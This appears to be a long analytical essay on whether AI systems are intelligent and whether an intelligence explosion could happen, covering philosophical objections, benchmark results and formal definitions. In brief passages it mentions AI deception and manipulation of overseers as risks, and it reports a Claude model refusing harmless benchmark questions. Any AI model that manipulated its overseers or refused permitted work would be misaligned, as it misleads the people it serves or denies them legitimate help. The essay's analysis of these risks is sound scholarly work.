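Beckmann and Butlin instead look inside the model, and suggest that its attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, gives a conversation something like psychological continuity. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), they compare two views about the personas, or characters, a model adopts. A mind might be a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona, or it might be all such stretches together, across every conversation with the same model. If the second view is right, one mind could be present in thousands of conversations at once, an arrangement that Crane thinks rules out a mind. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence preliminary and don't claim to have settled the matter.

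The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes nearly the reverse of Crane's complaint. He concludes that no continuous mind lies behind a chatbot's character, because several models may help to produce that character in one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute this. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) shows that a chatbot's own use of "I" doesn't help to choose among the candidates. "I" fits the conversation when the chatbot refers to what it said three messages ago, but has to mean something beyond the conversation when the chatbot says it may learn from the exchange, because retraining happens later.

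Crane can reply that identifying a unit, such as a conversation with one consistent voice, doesn't show that it has a mind. His other work of the same year doesn't rely on counting users. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) accuses Birch of failing to distinguish a simulation of a mind from a replica of one. He also accuses Birch of assuming the point in dispute, computational functionalism, which is the theory that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. His case against machine minds could therefore stand even if step 2 fails.

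The explosion argument doesn't depend on a single point of view in any case. Human researchers built the models together without a common point of view. They disagree, work on different problems and mostly don't know each other. A company could set ten thousand copies of a model to work on AI design in the same way.

The choice of unit changes how capable a system looks. Suppose one copy of a model solves a research problem 5% of the time, and a program can recognize a correct solution. If a hundred copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. An assessor who tests one copy will call the model weak at the problem, while one who tests the company's whole system will call that system nearly certain to succeed. They can resolve the disagreement by stating what they tested, without first deciding where the mind is.

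### Searle's review of Bostrom

John Searle made a more sweeping argument in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Luciano Floridi for the *New York Review of Books*. In Searle's earlier Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers convince people outside the room that he knows Chinese, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

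The review starts by distinguishing features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks from features that depend on people's attitudes. Summarizing it in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind, and money and marriage of the second. Searle puts machine computation in the second kind. He argues that when a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens in that person's mind, whereas a pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes, which count as adding because someone can interpret them that way. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) reprints the passage and calls it a "semantic quibble".

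Searle concludes from this that Bostrom's machines would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they could not decide on their own to destroy us. He allows that consciousness doesn't matter if we only want a computer to fly airplanes, drive cars or win at chess. But he thinks a malicious motive has to be a real motive, and that real motives require consciousness.

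Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behavior. Many of the dangers Hibbard lists involve no malice. A machine might deceive itself about its surroundings or manipulate the people whose approval it is supposed to earn. People competing with one another might use such machines carelessly.

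Searle compares a person with a spell-checking program and concludes that it would never make sense to credit any computer with mental states. A participant in a 2022 online discussion, *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, argues that this comparison can't support such a general conclusion or show that computers lack motivation in the sense Bostrom needs. For Bostrom's purposes, it is enough that a machine selects actions because they lead to a certain result and tries others when those fail.

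Even if Searle is right about computation, the electrical changes in a computer are real and have effects. A computer-controlled lathe would keep cutting the same part even if everyone who could interpret its program left the building. If a program rewrites another program to use half as much electricity, the electricity bill falls whether or not anybody regards the process as thinking. People have to decide what counts as an improvement, but if they choose electricity use as the standard, their interpretation of the process doesn't affect how much the new program uses.

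Searle's best example supports his opponents when the task is designing AI. He points out that a computer model of a heart is no use to a patient, whereas an artificial heart pumps blood without needing muscle tissue. He thinks an artificial brain would similarly have to reproduce whatever causes consciousness in real brains, perhaps in some other material. But unlike a simulated heart, which pumps no blood, a simulated chip designer could produce a design that a factory can use. Even if Searle insisted that it is a design only to someone who can read it, the finished chips would still run.

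O'Gorman doubts that there is a sharp line between duplicating a thing and merely modeling it. He asks whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in terror. An artificial heart copies one property of a heart and leaves out others, so we should ask which properties matter for a given purpose. Pumping matters to a surgeon, just as the ability to improve AI systems matters to someone forecasting an intelligence explosion. Searle's review gives no reason to think that this ability requires consciousness.

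### Does the ordinary word include experience?

A more modest objection is that people apply to AI a word that belongs to creatures with experiences. In the 2026 forum essay *What do we mean by the word 'Intelligence'?*, Baxter suggests that when people ordinarily call something intelligent, they mean something "embodied and experiential". Baxter borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about color in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new: what seeing red is like. Baxter thinks an AI system is worse off than Mary because it has no experiences at all.

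Baxter anticipates the reply that intelligent output is enough, and offers a thermostat as a counterexample. A thermostat registers the temperature and responds sensibly, but nobody calls it intelligent, supposedly because we sense that something is missing.

A thermostat lacks intelligence because it lacks range, probably not because it lacks experience. If it felt warm and cold, it would still do only one simple thing, and few people would call it intelligent. Mary's story is also awkward for Baxter, since she is a brilliant scientist before she leaves the room. Seeing red adds to her experience, but it is hard to believe that it makes her much more intelligent.

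Baxter may still be right about the word, since ordinary usage is too inconsistent to rule that out. The essay grants that a system could be highly capable without any inner life, and suggests that we may eventually need a different term for what AI systems have. Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to rename the intelligence explosion, but not to think it less likely.

### What a consciousness premise would have to show

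Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered this kind of objection in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They wrote that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its goals, and gave chess programs as an example of software that already pursues goals. Chalmers had taken the same approach two years earlier by defining intelligence through behavior.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate the two subjects more carefully in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that someone who asks whether a dog is conscious may want to know whether it really understands things, is aware of itself, or has experiences. They think the question about understanding becomes a quibble over definitions once a system handles enough unfamiliar tasks. They use "conscious" only to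 mean having experiences.

Self-awareness does matter for recursive self-improvement, because a system that redesigns itself needs a fairly accurate picture of how it works. But this kind of self-awareness is an ability, and researchers can test it without knowing whether the system is conscious. For example, they can ask a model to predict which problems it will get wrong, and then give it the problems.

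Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that consciousness might be important to how people think but unnecessary for machines doing the same work, just as a robotic arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. They guess that superintelligent machines would not be conscious, but say the guess is "not important to our argument" because they define intelligence by the ability to predict and steer the world.

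Someone can doubt that machines are conscious without doubting what they can do. Anil Seth, who is skeptical of conscious AI, warns in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that because intelligence and consciousness "go together in us", people are tempted to assume that they go together everywhere.

To argue from consciousness that an intelligence explosion can't happen, a critic would need to show both that the machines in question can't be conscious and that some ability needed for improving AI requires consciousness. Crane and Searle argue for the first claim, and only for machines that work by computation. Their arguments don't establish the second. Searle concedes that flying and playing chess don't require consciousness, and Baxter concedes this for capability in general.

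The second claim can also be tested. If it is true, unconscious machines will keep failing at some part of AI research. That part doesn't seem to be writing code, since Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Having good research ideas is a better candidate. But if machines did get stuck there, the failure itself would be the evidence against an intelligence explosion, and lack of consciousness would be only one possible explanation for it.

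Chalmers accepts that human-level AI might be impossible if consciousness is nonphysical, helps to control what the brain does, and can't be built or imitated. He considers the question open but thinks there is little evidence for such a strong form of dualism. Even if consciousness does help to produce behavior, he sees little reason to believe that nothing else could produce the same behavior.

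For moral status, consciousness may be the main question. A self-improvement process might run a huge number of copies, and if they can suffer, what happens to them matters whether or not the process accelerates. The dispute over units has practical consequences here, because a model holding 300,000 conversations might be one individual with interests, 300,000, or none. Yudkowsky and Soares think current systems are probably not conscious, but they say they are less sure each year and don't think it's silly to worry about mistreating them.

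Moral concern could also affect the intelligence explosion indirectly, because governments might restrict training runs if they came to believe that the runs harmed conscious beings. Such restrictions would be one of Chalmers's defeaters.

### If "intelligent" is a word of praise

Crane's claims about the word "intelligent" need a separate answer because they don't depend on consciousness. He points out that people can think unintelligently and still be thinking. Some people reason poorly about mathematics but understand other people very well, and we call this understanding emotional intelligence without supposing that a single psychological mechanism produces it. IQ tests cover a limited range of abilities, and Crane considers it a "narrow stipulation" to call those abilities "intelligence".

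An evaluation can still come with a scale. Diving judges can score and rank divers because they have agreed on what makes a good dive. Crane's better reason for denying a scale of intelligence is that the standards vary with the context. Comforting a grieving friend well and proving a theorem well are both intelligent, but there is no common standard for ranking one above the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, also from their online supplement, they answer "No. But there are levels AI hasn't reached". They reject the picture of intelligence as a fluid that researchers pump out of the ground, and they accept that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. So people who expect superintelligence can agree with Crane that there is no simple scale, but they reject the last step of his argument.

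A badly defined concept can be used to describe a real event, so Crane is too quick to conclude that there is no singularity "because it's based on this ill-defined concept". "Progress", like "intelligence", is an evaluative word, and no single scale ranks every society by it. A historian who called the Industrial Revolution an explosion of progress would be describing it badly, but the factories would still have existed, and a better historian could describe the change by measuring quantities of cotton and coal. Crane accepts that there are real questions about what human cognitive capacities are. If skill at designing AI is a capacity, or several, it can grow quickly even if there is no such thing as intelligence in general.

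Crane's objection is more effective against Hanson's "local" explosion than against one spread across large companies. Crane says many AI theorists hope to find the general form of intelligence and implement it in a computer. Only the local explosion requires a small team to make that discovery, and no team can make it if intelligence has no general form.

### Saying "capabilities" instead

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposed avoiding these disputes by talking about "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risks from AI. She had seen the word "intelligence" derail conversations because people define it differently, connect it with consciousness, or dismiss the risks on the ground that nobody can define it. She suggested replacing "superintelligence" with "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities".

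She then restated the case for concern in those terms, arguing that the world is on track to develop generally capable AI systems within a few decades and that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower humans. Her examples of the relevant capabilities include long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception. She didn't want to abolish the word "intelligence", because she thought it was worth studying whether AI systems really understand the world, but her point was that a system can be dangerous without real understanding.

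Replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" turns Searle's profound-sounding claim that "such machines have no intelligence" into one that is plainly false. Searle had already granted that computers can fly airplanes.

Readers pointed out in the comments that if the danger is that AI will be highly capable at deception, people will ask why anyone would build that capability. The word suggests that developers can choose which skills to include. One reply was that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable at everything. Another was that deception may arise as a by-product, just as a program that learns to play chess well may learn to use feints. The second reply relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system reasons to adopt the same means, such as gaining resources or misleading opponents. A commenter observed that people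 who think developers can simply leave deception out often reject instrumental convergence too, so going back to the word "intelligence" would not persuade them.

Another commenter preferred to alternate between "capabilities", "intelligence", "cognitive ability" and "general problem-solving ability". If a claim makes sense in one phrasing but not in another, the reader has found a confusion. "Cognitive ability" also suggests why these skills might rise together, and it excludes capabilities such as a robotic arm's strength.

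Krakovna expects the capabilities she lists to be correlated, and probably to increase as systems get larger. The word "intelligence" tends to imply this. Her proposal to say "capabilities" instead has the advantage of leaving it as a claim that could turn out to be false.

But her argument is about "generally capable" systems, and judging whether a system is generally capable again requires a way to add up its capabilities. Suppose a laboratory ranks three systems on three parts of AI research.

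| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A | B | C |
| Choosing research questions | B | C | A |
| Planning experiments | C | A | B |

Calling one system more capable than another when it is better at most tasks can produce a circular ranking. For example, a laboratory might compare systems A, B and C on writing code, choosing questions and planning experiments, and find that A is better than B at writing code and planning experiments, B is better than C at writing code and choosing questions, and C is better than A at choosing questions and planning experiments. The laboratory could then replace C with B, B with A and A with C, improving at two of the three tasks each time, and end up with the system it started with.

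Scoring each task and adding the scores would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how many points of coding are worth one point of choosing good questions. Crane's observation about evaluation holds up here, because people who value different things will choose different weights, and renaming the quantity doesn't help them choose.

The problem is easier for the explosion argument, which needs only the capabilities that help to build the next system. A laboratory could weight each skill by how much improving it would shorten that work, but the weights would change as skills improved. If writing code takes half the time needed to build a successor, faster coding saves a lot of time. Once coding takes only an hour, speeding it up further saves almost none, so a system that then improves only at coding is hardly more capable for this purpose.

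## Uneven and inconsistent performance: "strange intelligence"

AI systems combine abilities that few people have with mistakes that almost nobody would make, so their ranking can depend on how much weight each task is given. If a system that was better at one task was always better at the others, every set of weights would give the same ranking. Human abilities come close enough to this pattern to make a single ranking tempting. Critics cite the mistakes as proof that AI systems aren't really intelligent, and enthusiasts cite the abilities as proof that superintelligence is near.

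### No privileged scale

Both inferences rely on what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls the linear model of intelligence. This model places people, animals and machines, at least roughly, on a single scale. In this model, AI moves up the scale from narrow systems, which do one kind of task, to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Predictions of exponential growth in intelligence also depend on this model.

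Chilson and Schwitzgebel think human-level intelligence is a poor landmark for such a scale. It shifts over time. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect, for example, until machines mastered it. It is also vague, because whether a system with superhuman memory but poor eyesight counts as human-level depends on how the abilities are weighted. One set of weights might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give a very different number. No set of weights is privileged, and researchers have proved that formal definitions of intelligence have the same problem.

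The landmark is also centered on humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so we could measure machines against them instead. Humans have small working memories, do arithmetic slowly and find abstract logic hard. A dolphin could fault us for being unable to communicate by echolocation, just as we fault a chess program for being unable to find its way to city hall.

These problems would be less serious if a single capacity explained performance across many tasks, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out of "general intelligence" would exclude much of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as the capacity to use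 information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. On this definition, generality comes in degrees, but along a huge number of dimensions.

They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people waiting for a humanlike machine to signal that superintelligence is coming may never see one.

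They draw two conclusions about testing. The first is that a bizarre failure at one or a few tasks doesn't disprove great general ability. For example, engineers can make an image classifier give a picture an absurd label by changing it too slightly for anyone to see. Critics often conclude that the classifier never grasped the category, but optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody takes them as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

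A high score on one kind of test doesn't prove broad ability. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities, but the same may not be true of language models.

The argument works better against precise scores than against rough rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, so different weights sometimes give the same ranking. They also say that a single score loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Researchers can measure how weak those correlations are among AI models.

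### The Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs

Two events in November 2026 show how strange the profile has become. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge discovered the proof working with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, rather than as a traditional paper.

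The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checking programs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four further checks, all without errors. Claude produced the proof through months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, rather than from a single request, according to an account cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

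Four days after the proof came out, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of things people find easy. They gave 18 AI models 544 questions, more than half of them with images. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

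The researchers began with "seed" questions, keeping one only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. They then wrote variants that changed names, wording or layout but kept the underlying task. Four people tried each seed question without tools, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them solved. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining seed questions. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions each.

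Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the model's accuracy on a single try and a much stricter score for consistency. To pass a family on the strict score, a model must get all 16 answers right, four for each of the family's four questions.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
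| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict score. But all 18 models scored at least 98.5% when they needed only one right answer in 16, so they could nearly always solve at least one problem in a family.

Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged the position or orientation of objects, or miscounted them. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

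The best evidence that the models' intelligence is strange comes from comparing them with people. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final exam, the models did best on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Only the order is comparable because the two sets of questions differ, but if tasks had a single scale of difficulty, we would expect the same order for both.

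The exam doesn't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that had made models fail. It also doesn't show that the best models are less consistent than people, because nobody measured how often a person gets 16 out of 16. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra was more accurate than the human volunteers. Some failures were refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, lost 4.4 points on the strict score by refusing to answer harmless questions.

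The Claude models in the exam may not include the one Alpöge used. Even so, people would have badly underestimated such systems at number theory if they had seen only the mistakes about mugs and neon signs, and overestimated them at counting mugs if they had seen only the proof.

### Tests made for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can trust a short examination to show what a person understands because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. If a machine can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it may answer those questions perfectly and still be wrong about haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding",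 after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it under stated conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked whether given examples were genuine, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

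In another experiment, models generated examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged their own work. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. The rate was about 1.5% for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o, so even then inconsistency varied widely between models.

The study assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That is doubtful, since many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by also requiring a model to answer several practical questions correctly before crediting it with understanding. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on later tasks. But the study had no human comparison group, and the researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. The models also date from 2024 and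 early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

Regardless of those percentages, a good test for people concentrates on the mistakes people make, and a test for machines has to cover other mistakes as well. It's less clear that success on the human test is an "illusion of understanding", as Mancoridis and colleagues put it. A model that defines a concept correctly and then produces a good example 60% of the time has some ability to use the concept. Reporting the results for both tasks is more informative than deciding whether the understanding is real.

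The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar argument about method in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through nonhuman mechanisms, and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't tell us how they think.

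Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he knew when to stop by watching his questioners, who unknowingly relaxed when he reached the right number. He usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had to change the conditions so that arithmetic and watching people would lead to different answers, because more sums of the usual kind would never have revealed what Hans was doing.

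Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. A baby who doesn't reach for a hidden toy may have forgotten it, or may be unable to plan the reach. Likewise, a model that gives the wrong number of mugs may be bad at counting, or may count well but fail to see that two mugs overlap. A tester could find out which by describing the mugs in words.

### Random and systematic mistakes

In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the average shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got right on only some tries. GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have had only about a 70% chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. Its strict score was 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions.

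Some researchers expect random behavior to become more important as AI improves. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue a mistaken goal. He observed that people, the most intelligent creatures we know of, constantly undermine their own plans.

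He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, mostly researchers in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 organisms, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behavior fitted a single consistent set of goals. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

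Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several problems. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. A crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its aims. An agent can also become less coherent but more effective. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share it applies coherently falls by half, it still accomplishes five times as much. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks we should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

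Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They had models answer the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the random part. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, while one whose readings jump around has variance. The researchers calculated what share of the total error was random. A share of 0 means that a model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

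The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random tended to be. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error was random.

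The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

The forum essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers called the random share of a model's error "incoherence" and then drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. If an older model has a systematic error of 0.20 and a random error of 0.20, and a newer one has 0.01 and 0.04, the random share rises from 50% to 80%. The newer model therefore counts as more "incoherent", although it makes only a fifth as much random error. A rock would count as perfectly coherent by this measure because its behavior doesn't vary. The essay also finds the evidence on model size mixed at best.

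A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". The criticism leaves the paper's finding about long reasoning intact, since the essay mostly doesn't address it.

### Three claims about consistency

It is easy to run together the claims that intelligence requires consistency, that greater intelligence brings consistency, and that self-improvement requires consistency.

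Having an ability requires some consistency. A person who correctly predicts half of all coin tosses has no skill at predicting them. But people got about 9% of the exam's easy questions wrong, so a requirement of near-perfect consistency would exclude them. A physicist who has one brilliant idea a year and often loses her keys is intelligent by any ordinary standard. Crane's requirement of a single point of view is a separate one, because a creature that has a single point of view can still be erratic.

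Whether greater intelligence brings consistency is an empirical question, and recent models have mostly become more consistent as they have become more capable. On the exam's strict score, GPT-6 Astra got 83.4% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But the more capable model isn't always more consistent. Google's mid-range model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored about five points higher than the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. The hot mess experiments are compatible with this progress because they concern what kind of errors remain, not how many.

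Self-improvement seems to need consistency because building a better AI system takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil everything after it. The steps include preparing the data, writing the training code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and one error ruins the project, then a project of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

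Now add a checker that catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one. The system repeats a rejected step until the checker accepts it. For a system that gets 99% of steps right, the chance that an accepted step is right is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999

| Steps | 99% reliable, unchecked | 99% reliable, checked | 99.9% reliable, unchecked | 99.9% reliable, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
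| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

Without checking, a system that is 99% reliable at each step will almost never finish a thousand steps correctly. Cutting its error rate to a tenth makes success reasonably common. An imperfect checker can help almost as much, with only about 1% more attempts. Self-improvement therefore requires the whole process, including its checks, to be reliable, but not necessarily the model itself. Similarly, evolution has produced eyes and brains from random copying errors, most of them useless or harmful, because natural selection removed the failures.

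The Riemann proof, an extreme case, depends on 1,484,729 declarations in Lean, such as definitions and theorems, some of them from the existing library. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be about 23%. Because Lean rejects invalid steps, Claude's mistakes could waste time and money but could not make the finished proof wrong.

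AI research has no equivalent of Lean. Tests catch many programming errors within minutes, but testing whether a new training method works may take weeks and a lot of computing power. If failures are visible, a laboratory can start again. A project with a 36.6% chance of success needs fewer than three attempts on average to succeed, while one with a 0.004% chance needs more than 20,000.

Checking also works much better against random mistakes than systematic ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three tries is right 97.2% of the time. If it fails the same 10% of questions every time, voting doesn't help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic error stayed the same. For self-improvement, a system that makes random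 mistakes may therefore be easier to manage than one that is consistently wrong, except when an action can't be undone, because there is no second try to average with the first.

A second model won't always catch the first one's mistakes. In one family of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. If models make the same mistakes about AI research, a laboratory that uses one model to check another may build those mistakes into the next generation. If each generation had a 1% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw that damages its ability to design a successor, the chance of at least one such flaw after 100 generations would be 63%. The laboratory could go back to an earlier model only if someone noticed the flaw.

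## Formal definitions by Legg and Hutter and by Chollet

Any single score for an uneven set of abilities depends on how people choose to weight them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried instead to derive the weights from the theory of computation, so that one scale could cover people, flies, chess programs and machines not yet built. They condensed some 70 informal definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

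### A score summed over every environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that learns will change its guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so almost any game or job fits this form.

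The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
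- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so someone has to choose a "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but no sensible person would expect 58.

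Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment compatible with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

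In this definition, an agent's consciousness and understanding matter only if they affect its rewards. The definition also leaves out how much computation the agent needs. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, and agent B does the opposite. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. On another they are 3, 1 and 2 bits long.

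| | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight, machine 1 | Weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Environment 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With the first machine, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375. With the second, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.75, so changing the machine reverses the ranking of the same two agents.

Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the measure's virtues, writing that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria", but they also admit that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They were partly reassured by a theorem that switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. But even a very short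 translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

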